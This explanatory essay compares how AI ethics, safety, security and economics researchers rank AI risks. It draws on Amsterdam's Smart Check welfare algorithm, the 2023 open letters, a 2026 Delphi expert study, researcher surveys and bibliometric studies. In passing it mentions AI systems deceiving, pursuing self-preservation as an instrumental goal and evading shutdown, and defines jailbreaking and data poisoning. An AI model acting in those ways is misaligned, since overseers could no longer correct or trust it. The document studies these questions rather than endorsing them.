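# AI risks that several research fields rank highly, and proposals for shared agendas

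## Four research fields and what it means for them to agree

Researchers in four fields study the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) can do. Researchers in AI ethics work on fairness, accountability, rights and the social effects of AI. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend and behave as people intend. Their work is part of AI safety, the wider effort to prevent serious accidents, misuse and loss of control. Security researchers study how an attacker could break a system or turn it against others. Economists measure how AI affects jobs, incomes and public spending.

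These groups have separate histories, and some of their members have quarrelled in public. Yet a few hazards rank near the top of many of their lists, including concentration of power, job losses, unreliable systems in places like hospitals, and AI-assisted cyberattacks. The usual term for this is convergence, which means that people in different fields think a hazard deserves priority, whether or not they agree on its cause or remedy. How much this agreement matters depends on what exactly they agree about.

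### One welfare algorithm under four kinds of scrutiny

In 2019 the city of Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a program to screen applications for welfare benefits. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) recounts its history. At the time, a caseworker read each application and passed suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant and sometimes visit the home unannounced. Smart Check was to take over that first reading by computing a risk score from 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and the number of addresses on file. The city hoped to conduct fewer investigations, with more of them justified, and to save €2.4 million a year.

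An ethics researcher would first ask whether the people the system wrongly suspects come disproportionately from one group. The evidence is an audit of error rates and testimony from those affected, and both exist for Amsterdam. The figures below are for the city's original model and come from *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that obtained the model from the city.

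| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the whole group | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not warrant investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model treats non-Dutch applicants worse on three of these measures and Dutch applicants worse on the last, because a flag against a Dutch person is more often mistaken. Tuning the model could not make all four measures equal. The share of a whole group that the model wrongly flags equals its error rate among blameless applicants multiplied by the blameless fraction of the group. If that fraction differs between groups, equalising either quantity makes the other unequal, unless the model never flags a blameless person. The fraction did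 differ here, since the figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data were labelled "investigation-worthy", compared with 47% of the Dutch. City staff had assigned those labels, and the city admitted that the labelling was open to subjective interpretation. The gap might therefore reflect real differences between applications or old prejudice among the people who judged them, and we can't tell which from the table.

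Alignment researchers would focus more on the label itself. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, observe that safety researchers often diagnose failure as a mis-specified objective, while ethics researchers see a social and technical system that reproduces historical inequities. Smart Check fits the safety diagnosis fairly well. The city wanted to find seriously faulty applications, but it trained the model to reproduce past judgements about which cases merited a closer look. It also trained the model on a population unlike the real one. More than half of the training cases carried the "investigation-worthy" label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries. Safety researchers call this problem distributional shift, and the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* put it on their agenda. A welfare score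 is a minor case by the field's standards. Safety researchers most fear a far more capable system that pursues the wrong objective and that nobody can correct. They look for evidence in benchmarks, controlled tests and red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave.

A security researcher would focus on the dishonest applicant. Amsterdam disclosed the 15 characteristics and gave the reporters several versions of the model, which they used to study how the system would score a hypothetical welfare recipient. A fraudster with the same files could test an application and adjust it until it passed. The financial records behind such a system are also worth stealing. In security research, harm means that someone has gained access or influence they should not have, and the most persuasive evidence is an attack that works.

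Economists would want to know what happened to everyone who applied, including people who were never accused of anything. The best example comes from Indiana, which in 2006 gave IBM a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract to automate the work of welfare caseworkers. IBM processed applications for only two-thirds of the state's counties, so Wu and Meyer (2023), in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, could compare those counties with the rest. Using linked records on nearly 3 million recipients, they found that a year after automation, enrolment had fallen by 15% in food assistance, 24% in cash assistance for families and 4% in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. They attributed the differences between programmes largely to the burden of recertification, or proving one's eligibility again. An audit of false accusations would miss this harm. The technology is old,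 but the same method would work for a modern system.

Researchers in these fields do prefer different kinds of evidence, but the differences are less sharp than the sketches suggest. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. It asked how useful it is to study people directly, for instance by testing a remedy with users, compared with methods that need no human subjects, such as automated benchmarks. In the paper's statistical model, researchers with a sociotechnical background, who study technology together with its social setting, rated human studies 0.74 points higher than the other methods. This preference was 0.32 points smaller among technical researchers. One technical interviewee thought qualitative evidence was perhaps "easier to manipulate" than numbers, while a sociotechnical one insisted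 that "you can still learn a lot from 10 people".

### Hazard, risk and priority

A hazard is a possible source of harm, such as a score that gets an honest applicant investigated. Risk combines the hazard with the likelihood and severity of the harm. In Amsterdam, even before Smart Check, more than half of the investigations into applications found no wrongdoing, so the likelihood was not small. The harm ranged from an unpleasant interview to delayed payments and debt. Researchers often multiply likelihood by severity, which is how Bo and colleagues defined risk for their survey.

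Priority means what should get money and attention first, and multiplying probability by harm doesn't settle it. Suppose a biased benefits system has a one-in-ten chance of seriously harming 1,000 people, and a catastrophe has a one-in-a-million chance of harming 100 million people just as badly. Each would harm 100 people on average. Someone who gives extra weight to the worst-off will want to fix the benefits system first if its victims are already poor. The catastrophe may come first for someone who counts future generations, because it could also keep future people from being born.

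Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, find roughly these two attitudes in the work of the two best-known communities. As they read it, alignment research expresses mainly utilitarian values, while ethics research prioritizes the people who carry most of the burdens. They also describe a plainer disagreement about likelihood. Alignment researchers generally expect that continued progress will eventually make it possible to build autonomous agents beyond human control, while ethics researchers generally think the chance of this in the foreseeable future is negligible.

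In the survey by Bo and colleagues, the disciplines differed surprisingly little on how serious the risks were. Respondents rated both biased decisions and human extinction among the higher risks in a set of four scenarios. The one clear difference was that governance researchers thought the scenarios were more imminent. But Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference meant to bring safety and ethics researchers together, and people who attend it are probably readier than most to take both kinds of risk seriously.

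### Agreement on the hazard, the cause and the remedy

People who agree that a hazard matters may still disagree about what causes it or, if they agree on the cause, about what to do. All of these disagreements arose in Amsterdam within about four years.

The people involved hardly disagreed about the hazard. They all knew that the Dutch authorities, using algorithmic risk profiles, had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of child care benefits fraud, and that the government had resigned over it in 2021. The officials behind Smart Check and their critics both wanted to avoid a repeat.

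Opinions about the cause varied more. Sennay Ghebreab, a scientist whose laboratory the city consulted, warned that a model trained on past investigations would learn the errors of past investigators. Henk Kroon, an advocate for welfare recipients, worried more about the institution, in which officials could "hide themselves behind digital walls". Hilde Weerts, a fairness researcher, argues more broadly in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that preventing discrimination means addressing its deeper causes, which optimising the algorithm afterwards does not do.

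They openly disagreed about the remedy. The city's team tried to repair the model by reweighting its training data. "Investigation-worthy" cases counted for less if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and for more if the applicant had a Western one, and the team adjusted the remaining cases the opposite way. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that checks such systems for ministries, would allow profiling of welfare recipients only under strictly defined conditions. Amnesty International wanted no AI in such decisions. The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and advocates that advised the city, asked the city to stop the experiment, calling the algorithm disproportionate because only around 3% of applications were fraudulent.

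A pilot on live applications from June to August 2023 went against the repairers. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model wrongly flagging women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. The number of investigations mostly rose, and the city shelved the system that November. This doesn't quite prove the abolitionists right. Lighthouse Reports thought the excess flags came from a badly set threshold, which the city could easily have raised, although the reversed bias was harder to explain. The human caseworkers had biases too, and wrongly investigated women more often than men, which dropping the algorithm did not fix.

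None of these people spoke for one of the four fields, but the fields would divide in a similar way. An ethics researcher would want the city to publish how the score works so that applicants can contest it. A security researcher, equally worried about the system misjudging people, might want to keep the details from anyone who could exploit them. An alignment researcher would redefine the target and test the model under realistic conditions, while an economist might find that shorter forms help more people than a better model does. Yet all four could well answer yes if asked whether unreliable AI in public benefits is a serious concern.

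### The letters of 2023

The argument over priorities reached the newspapers in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that has collected more than 31,000 signatures. The institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would check. The institute also wanted new regulators, watermarks to distinguish real from synthetic material, liability for harm, and public money for technical safety research. It cited risks ranging from propaganda and lost jobs to "nonhuman minds that might eventually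 outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us".

The letter's first note cites *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell on the harms of ever larger language models. The four criticised the letter in the DAIR Institute's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They called the harms of "so-called AI" real and present, and attributed them to the people and corporations that deploy automated systems. They asked regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking, but objected to "fearmongering and AI hype", as Fox Business reported in *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign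 citing their research*, Mitchell objected that the letter "asserts a set of priorities" that benefits supporters of the Future of Life Institute, which published it.

This reverses the Amsterdam pattern. The two sides agreed on part of a remedy but disputed which hazard came first and who was responsible for it. Agreement on a measure therefore doesn't show agreement on the danger, or vice versa.

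On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a much shorter statement. According to the centre's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories held that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war, which is nearly the full text. In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the centre said that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks and that a short statement might help. It added in the press release that society must also address harms already being felt.

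The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, the security scholar Dawn Song, and economists and ethicists. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies building the systems in question, also signed. The sentence names a hazard and gives it a priority but assigns no cause and asks for no particular measure, so people who wanted different remedies, or had none in mind, could all sign it. The pause letter left less room for such differences, but the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) concedes that even that letter's signatories did not all agree with it completely. Later open letters have been more specific about what they would forbid.

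### More than two camps

Press coverage tended to present this as a fight between people worried about present harms and people worried about the end of the world, each accusing the other of distraction. Bristow and colleagues call the division a false binary, arguing that the two camps overlap and disagree internally, and that many people fit neither. Security professionals, regulators and open-source developers have their own outlooks. People's views on extinction also do not reliably predict whether they think AI companies threaten democracy by concentrating power, or whether they think openly released models are dangerous. Even critics of the pause letter disliked it for quite different reasons, as a reporter noted in Fortune's *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* (2023).

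AI ethics is also divided. In *Competing narratives in AI ethics*, Watson, Mökander and Floridi (2024) place its debates between two extremes. One expects better technology to solve social problems, and the other stresses the unacceptable risks of AI systems.

Bristow and colleagues also find a good deal of common ground between the two communities. Both distrust the way technology companies treat their responsibilities, support many of the same policies, and fear that design flaws built in now will be hard to reverse. Bristow and colleagues use a distinction from the philosopher John Rawls to explain how this agreement can coexist with so much hostility. A concept is a general idea that people can share, such as justice or safety, and a conception is one detailed interpretation of it. A critic can reject the conception of AI safety that gives superhuman AI a central place in human history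 and still want AI to be safe.

Their case rests on examples, and they know of no comprehensive map of opinion that shows how many people hold the mixed views they describe. In the survey by Bo and colleagues, 77 of 93 respondents identified with more than one research area, which gives the case some support. But technical researchers reported the least collaboration across disciplines, and Roytburg and Miller found that safety and ethics authors seldom write papers together. People can hold overlapping views without working together, so signatures and lists of co-authors are not good substitutes for asking experts, one hazard at a time, what worries them.

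## What expert rankings show

In June 2026, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland published *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study that asked experts about AI's hazards one at a time. They used the Delphi method, an anonymous survey in several rounds in which experts see one another's answers and reasons and may revise their own. The study leads with a ranking of risks by severity, which shows almost nothing about whether different fields agree. A second ranking, of the risks the experts personally worried about most, is more useful for that question but only partly answers it.

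### How the Delphi study worked

The researchers recruited 272 people from 37 countries. Each needed at least two years in a relevant job, such as AI research or policy, or three substantial publications on AI risk and governance. They took their list of hazards from Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), who had gathered risks from existing frameworks and sorted them into seven domains and 24 narrower categories. The misinformation domain, for instance, has one category for false or misleading information and another for the loss of a shared sense of reality.

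In the first round, in September 2025, participants marked the categories in which they had expertise. To estimate how much harm AI would do by 2030 in each of these categories, they distributed 100 points over five levels: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. "Substantial" could mean up to 99 deaths and "severe" up to a million. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or something comparable, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. An expert who gave the levels 10, 20, 40, 20 and 10 points was assigning a 10% chance of catastrophe and an average severity of 3.0 on a scale from one to five.

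Participants gave their estimates for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations take no additional measures against AI risks, and in "pragmatic mitigations" they make cost-effective efforts. In October and November, participants saw charts of the group's answers along with anonymous comments, and could change their own estimates. Of the 272 participants, 214 completed all three rounds.

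These five risks had the highest average severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | about 22% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | about 17% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18% | 11% |
| False information | 13% | between 5% and 10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities, such as deception or weapons development, with which an AI system could cause mass harm. "Competitive dynamics" means a race in which companies or states release unsafe systems, and "power centralization" is the study's term for concentration of power.

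With mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%: the three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). Competitive dynamics fell well below 10%, possibly because experts think policy can slow a race, though a risk that starts high also has more room to fall. The researchers deliberately left "pragmatic" vague, so different experts may have imagined different policies.

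### Reading the percentages

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. These risks are surely not independent, since one AI-assisted attack could count under several headings. If they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%, but the panel did not estimate this combined chance.

The definition of catastrophe is also broad. One expert doubted that pragmatic measures could keep the cost of discriminatory AI below $20 billion a year, which would add up to $100 billion over the five years. That would be a great deal of harm, but probably not what readers imagine when they hear "catastrophic AI risk". Participants in forecasting tournaments have put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at only 0.01% to 0.35%, partly because the tournaments set stricter thresholds, such as 800 million deaths.

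The order of the top five also doesn't mean much. Weapons and cyberattacks scored 3.49 for average severity, power centralization 3.47 and false information 3.44. A ranking by chance of catastrophe would have looked different, since the experts thought false information less likely to cause one than misaligned AI, which they put at about 17%. False information still made the list because the severity score averages all five levels, and the experts evidently expected it to do a lot of serious harm short of catastrophe.

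### Specialists rated their own subjects

Participants in the Delphi study rated severity only for the categories in which they had claimed expertise, so the resulting ranking doesn't show that different fields agree. Similarly, a hospital could combine its heart surgeons' ratings of how deadly heart disease is with its oncologists' ratings of how deadly cancer is, and the table might be useful, but it wouldn't show that the two departments agree.

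While 163 people claimed expertise in the lack of transparency of AI systems, only 34 did so for environmental harm. The 12% figure for environmental harm therefore comes from at most 34 people, and the severity ratings leave out the other 238 people's views of that risk. Specialists know more about their risk than outsiders do, but they may have chosen it because it worried them, and the researchers acknowledge that specialists' concern may be unusually high.

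The average participant claimed expertise in more than eight of the 24 categories, so many people rated risks from several domains. But we can't tell from the ranking whether an economist would find misaligned AI as threatening as an alignment researcher does.

### What the whole panel worried about

The researchers also showed all participants the 24 categories and asked them to choose up to three that concerned them most over the next five years. The table compares the five most common answers with the share of participants who had claimed expertise in each category.

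| Risk | Chose it among their top three | Claimed expertise in it |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% | 30.9% |
| Power centralization | 23.5% | 29.4% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% | 35.3% |
| Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% | 41.2% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% | 44.1% |

If every expert had picked three of the 24 categories at random, each category's expected share would have been 3/24, or 12.5% of participants. In a panel this size, chance typically shifts a category's share by about two percentage points and would rarely push any of the 24 above 19%. All five risks in the table are above that, so the experts' concerns do cluster, but only loosely. Weapons and cyberattacks was chosen about twice as often as expected by chance, yet nearly three-quarters of the experts left it out of their top three. The researchers describe the answers as dispersed.

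This still doesn't settle whether fields agree, because more people claimed expertise in each risk in the table (second column of figures) than chose it as a top concern. In principle, every vote for weapons and cyberattacks could have come from people who specialise in them, and likewise for the other risks. I would be astonished if the votes had split so neatly, but the pooled percentages can't rule it out.

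Comparing research fields requires answers broken down by expertise, which the study's supplement does not provide. The charts in MIT's *Delphi findings* let readers compare scenarios, severity levels and domains, but not groups of experts. The survey by Bo and colleagues did compare disciplines, but only on four scenarios.

The two rankings also disagree in places. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth by concern and 20th by severity. Competitive dynamics was among the five most severe risks but not among the five most common concerns, perhaps because it leads to other risks on the list. Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, called it an "instrumental risk that creates other risks" when he spoke to Burnham for *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*. Someone who fears an AI race because it could lead to cyberattacks may choose cyberattacks instead.

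### How much agreement luck would produce

Imagine that the breakdown existed and that each of the four fields had its own top five. If each field drew its five at random, a given risk would have a 5/24 chance of making any one list and a (5/24)^4 chance, about 0.0019, of making all four. Across 24 risks, the expected number in common is

24 × (5/24)^4 ≈ 0.05.

Even one risk on all four lists would therefore be good evidence that the overlap was not due to chance. Agreement among only some of the fields is much more likely to arise by chance. The same random draws would put, on average, about 0.7 risks on at least three of the four lists and between four and five on at least two, so anyone looking for risks that two fields share will almost certainly find some.

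The fields' rankings can easily overlap more than random choice would predict, because researchers read the same news and, in a survey, choose from the same list. Four matching lists would show that the fields agree, but not that they reached their conclusions independently.

### Broad and narrow categories

The way a survey groups risks can affect apparent agreement more than the experts' opinions do. In the same random draws of five risks from 24, a match could instead be counted whenever all four fields have chosen something from the same domain. Two of the seven domains contain six risks each. A random top five has about an 80% chance of including at least one risk from a domain that size, so all four lists will do so about 41% of the time. Across all seven domains, the expected number of shared domains is 1.0, compared with 0.05 shared risks, so the same lists show more than twenty times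 as much apparent agreement. For example, an economist worried about unemployment and an ethicist worried about the electricity that data centres use would be counted as agreeing about "socioeconomic and environmental harm".

Some of the 24 categories are broad. "Weapons and cyberattacks" includes malware, autonomous weapons, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The researchers concede that it ranges from state weapons programmes to lone attackers with off-the-shelf tools. The category might not have ranked first if they had divided it. "Dangerous capabilities" covers both people misusing an AI system and systems pursuing their own goals, so a security researcher and an alignment researcher could both choose it while fearing different events.

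Narrow categories can hide agreement. Disinformation and loss of consensus reality overlap, and an expert worried about propaganda could reasonably choose either. If the researchers had merged them, between 22% and 44% of the panel would have chosen the combined category, depending on how many people had picked both, and it might well have ranked above weapons and cyberattacks. But random choice would also select the merged category about 24% of the time, compared with 12.5% for each original category, so it could be chosen more often yet exceed chance by less.

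### Who answered, and what they agreed on

The panel's members came from 37 countries, but 79% of the 211 who gave a region were from North America or Europe. Seventeen were from Asia, 15 from Oceania, and five from Latin America and Africa combined. A panel with more members from countries that import most of their AI might have ranked power centralization differently, though it's hard to guess whether higher or lower.

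The participants were also partly self-selected. The researchers invited 826 people directly or through colleagues' nominations, and 163 of them completed the survey. Other participants came through professional networks or a public self-nomination form. People who volunteer for a long survey on AI risk are probably more worried about it than those who ignore the invitation. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design, but according to MIT, the bank did not influence the data or their interpretation.

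The researchers did not test for consensus on severity, which is a more serious gap for anyone looking for convergence. They reported averages, which can hide disagreement. A mean of 17% could come from a panel in which everyone says 17%, or from one in which half say 2% and half say 32%. The comments on misaligned AI suggest a split. Some experts thought the risk implausible with current systems, while others thought it unlikely but potentially "rapidly catastrophic". The researchers report that severity estimates differed most in the probability given to the worst outcomes.

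The study did test for agreement on two other questions, who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for dealing with it. Agreement required at least 90% of the ratings to lie within one point of the median on a five-point scale, with a majority on the median itself. For most risks, the experts met this standard when they rated AI users and affected members of the public as highly vulnerable, and when they assigned the main responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide range of tasks. They also gave governments and regulators a large share. The best-documented agreement in the study is therefore about who should act, and it covers risks whose relative severity remains uncertain. However, only people who declared expertise in a risk rated it, and they had seen the group's earlier answers, which may have drawn their ratings closer together.

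### Surveys of AI researchers

People who study AI risk for a living might be expected to find it worrying, so it helps to ask researchers who mostly build or study AI itself. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. They did so in autumn 2023, and the answers are now mainly of historical interest. About half of the respondents rated 11 scenarios for the concern each deserved over the next thirty years. The leading ones, by the share who called for "substantial" or "extreme" concern, were:

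- the spread of false information, such as deepfakes (86%)
- manipulation of public opinion on a large scale (79%)
- dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses (73%)
- authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations (73%)
- worsening economic inequality (71%)

These percentages are far higher than the Delphi study's, but the two are not comparable because respondents could be concerned about all 11 scenarios, whereas the Delphi participants had only three choices. The order is more informative. Manipulated information, weapons and concentrated power come near the top in both surveys, although the respondents, questions and time horizons differed. This is probably the best evidence in either survey that the worry extends beyond risk specialists. However, the comparison is between AI researchers and risk experts, so it doesn't show what economists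 or security researchers think as groups. The match is also loose, since a dictator with surveillance software and a company with a monopoly are different kinds of concentrated power.

Grace and colleagues found that 70% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research more priority. Some respondents saw a definition of safety research that included an ethics topic, work on bias and fair decisions, and others saw one that did not mention it, but the two groups' answers did not differ significantly. Respondents were divided on the pace of AI progress, with 35% saying they would be most optimistic about humanity's future if it slowed down and 38% if it sped up.

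Only 15% of the people contacted took part, and their answers depended heavily on wording. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but they gave the same chance of every occupation being fully automated only by 2116, although the two are nearly the same thing. If wording can move a date by almost seventy years, the Delphi study's percentages should be treated with similar caution. Its comparisons between risks are somewhat more reliable, because the wording was the same for each.

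Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, examined where AI researchers disagree by surveying 111 people, about 10% of those contacted, and comparing safety researchers, academics and industry staff. The safety group's average scores are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven people supplied them. No group represented ethics, security or economics.

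The respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
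| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

Academics, industry staff and safety researchers all leaned towards concern about catastrophic risks and rejected the idea that safety work is a waste of time. But academics and industry staff also leaned towards calling those risks overstated, while safety researchers firmly disagreed. Someone can consistently think that a risk deserves attention and that it gets too much. A survey with only the question about concern would have shown broad agreement, with 77% in favour.

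Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. One concept in that research is "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. Respondents who knew the term were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. People who are already worried may also be the ones who read the literature. Field also had respondents read a short passage, usually a warning about AI or other technologies, and their opinions hardly changed.

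## What publications show: common problems, separate authors

Publications show what researchers spend their time on, which surveys of their worries don't record. Two studies have compared publications in AI ethics and AI safety, one by the problems that papers address and the other by who writes papers together. They found that the two fields work on many of the same problems but that their members seldom do so together.

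### Collecting and sorting the papers

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,770 ethics papers (1,775 in a later revision) with 1,780 safety papers, using a cutoff of 9 July 2025. The ethics papers were everything since 2018 from the field's two main conferences, AIES and FAccT. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, and much of its research appears as preprints and blog posts. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh therefore began with 383 safety papers from their earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), and added 1,397 by 35 laboratories and a number of individual researchers.

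The study selected ethics papers by where they were published and safety papers mostly by who wrote them. Large laboratories such as Google DeepMind and Meta publish a lot of ordinary machine learning research, and some of it seems to have been counted as safety research. One of the most common safety risks in the final count, with 282 papers, is "suboptimal modeling choices", a problem any engineer could face.

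Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh first used software to map words that tend to occur together in the titles and abstracts and to group the papers by topic. They used the results to draft a list of risks for each field, which they refined over three rounds. One of them then read the titles and abstracts and assigned each paper up to three risks, once using only the list for the paper's own field and once using both lists. The papers and categories appeared in random order to reduce bias, but the two acknowledge that nobody coded the papers independently as a check. When an ethics paper received a safety label, the overlap therefore depends on how one person read an abstract, and that person was co-writing an argument for more cooperation between the fields.

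### Seven shared problems

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh highlight seven problems that both fields address, usually with different questions in mind.

| Shared problem | Typical concern in ethics | Typical concern in safety |
|---|---|---|
| Poor explainability | Whether people can understand and contest a decision | What happens inside the model |
| Misspecified systems | Misunderstandings and biases that emerge in use | Wrongly stated requirements or goals |
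| Faulty benchmarks | Whether tests measure fairness properly | Whether tests overstate performance or miss dangers |
| Weak governance | Who is liable and accountable | How to keep systems reliable throughout their life |
| Opaque data | Where data came from, and whether anyone had a right to use it | How data affects what a model can do and memorises |
| Shifting data | Whether a system stays fair | Whether a system keeps working |
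| Malicious use | Deepfakes and immoral commands to robots, and lately jailbreaking | Jailbreaking and poisoned training data |

(Jailbreaking means getting a model to ignore its safeguards.)

Ethics and safety researchers both study explainability, but their work is often quite different. The ethics category for poor explanations has 152 papers, and the safety category for lack of interpretability has 132. If a bank's model refuses someone a loan, an ethics researcher wants the applicant to learn something usable, for example that the bank would have approved the loan if her income had been €300 a month higher. She can then correct a mistake in her file or argue that income is the wrong test. Changing the model's inputs and observing its answers is enough to find this out. A complete diagram of the internal components that produced the refusal would be of no use to her. A safety researcher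 working on mechanistic interpretability wants to identify those components, partly in order to notice if a more capable model is pursuing something its operators did not intend.

Safety and ethics research share some tools, such as saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that most affected the output. But when Silva and Oduro (2026) had an AI model sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences for *Whose Safety?*, it put 761 under interpretability, as safety research, and only 31 under explanations for affected people, as ethics research. They had instructed the model to separate the two.

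Safety and ethics research also differ on distributional shift, the change in data seen in Amsterdam's Smart Check, though less than on explainability. For example, a diagnostic model might be right 90% of the time for two groups of patients, then move to a hospital where 90% of patients belong to one group and 10% to the other. If its accuracy rises to 91% for the larger group and falls to 75% for the smaller, overall accuracy drops only to 89.4%. A safety researcher checking average performance might pass the model, while an ethics researcher comparing the groups would not. Still, each could adopt the other's test in an afternoon, which is hardly true of explainability.

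Researchers in AI ethics and AI safety make much the same complaint about benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI systems. For the revised version of their study, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined 163 papers that engage with the other field or combine the concerns of both. About three-quarters of these papers, from either field, discuss what evaluations of AI can establish. One ethics paper objects that many benchmarks never define what they measure. A safety paper warns that a probe meant to detect whether a model treats a sentence as true may only be detecting the word "not". Because these papers are unusually outward-looking, the three-quarters figure does not describe either field as a whole.

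Malicious use is the weakest of the seven. The malicious uses on the ethics list together received 33 of roughly 4,100 labels, compared with 843 for bias in automated decisions. "Jailbreaking and cyberattacks" received seven, while jailbreaking alone received 82 on the safety list.

### Are the papers becoming more alike?

In the March 2026 version of the study, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also reported that safety papers had been growing more similar to ethics papers. They measured this with a program called SentenceBERT, which turns each text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two such lists, a and b:

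cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The bottom divides by their lengths so that only direction counts. Texts whose lists point the same way score 1, and unrelated texts score near 0. Averaging the score each year over all pairs of one safety paper and one ethics paper shows whether the fields are becoming more similar.

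They warned that AI-assisted writing may contribute to the trend, and a crude version of the method shows how. Suppose the numbers are simply counts of the words "fairness", "model" and "attack". An ethics abstract with counts (3, 4, 0) and a safety abstract with (0, 4, 3) have a similarity of 16/25, or 0.64. If both authors use a writing assistant that inserts "crucial" five times into each abstract, and that word is counted too, the similarity rises to 41/50, or 0.82, although neither abstract has changed subject. SentenceBERT doesn't count words and should be less sensitive to such changes, but style can still affect its results.

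The trend may also reflect a shared subject, since safety research has moved towards language models and ethics researchers write about chatbots too. According to Silva and Oduro, work on attacking, defending and constraining models grew from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025, although 2020 had only 34 safety papers. The method also detects disagreement poorly. It would probably score an abstract calling extinction an urgent risk as quite similar to one calling it a distraction. The main text of the revised study still describes the measurement but no longer reports the trend, and relying on the trend would be unwise.

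The revision includes a more direct test, in which an AI model, GPT-6 Luna, read the full papers and rated how far each one engaged with the other field's positions and integrated the concerns of both fields. It rated 95.4% of papers low on both measures. About 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never mention the other field. Only 59 papers engaged with the other field and integrated its concerns, and 32 engaged mainly to reject it, so the open hostility of 2023 is even rarer in the research literature than cooperation. These small counts are somewhat uncertain. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored a sample themselves, their agreement with the model was modest at first, and became substantial only after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their scores.

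### Who writes with whom

In a December 2025 study, Roytburg and Miller examined co-authorship in AI safety and ethics research rather than the papers' conclusions. They collected 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conferences, most of them on machine learning or language processing. They kept papers containing at least one term from a list of safety keywords or a list of ethics keywords, then had an AI model discard the irrelevant ones, which left 6,442. A paper with only safety keywords counted as pure safety, one with only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and the remaining 9.5% as mixed. They classified authors the same way, based on all their papers, and linked any two who had written a paper together. They excluded authors with only one paper, which left 4,564.

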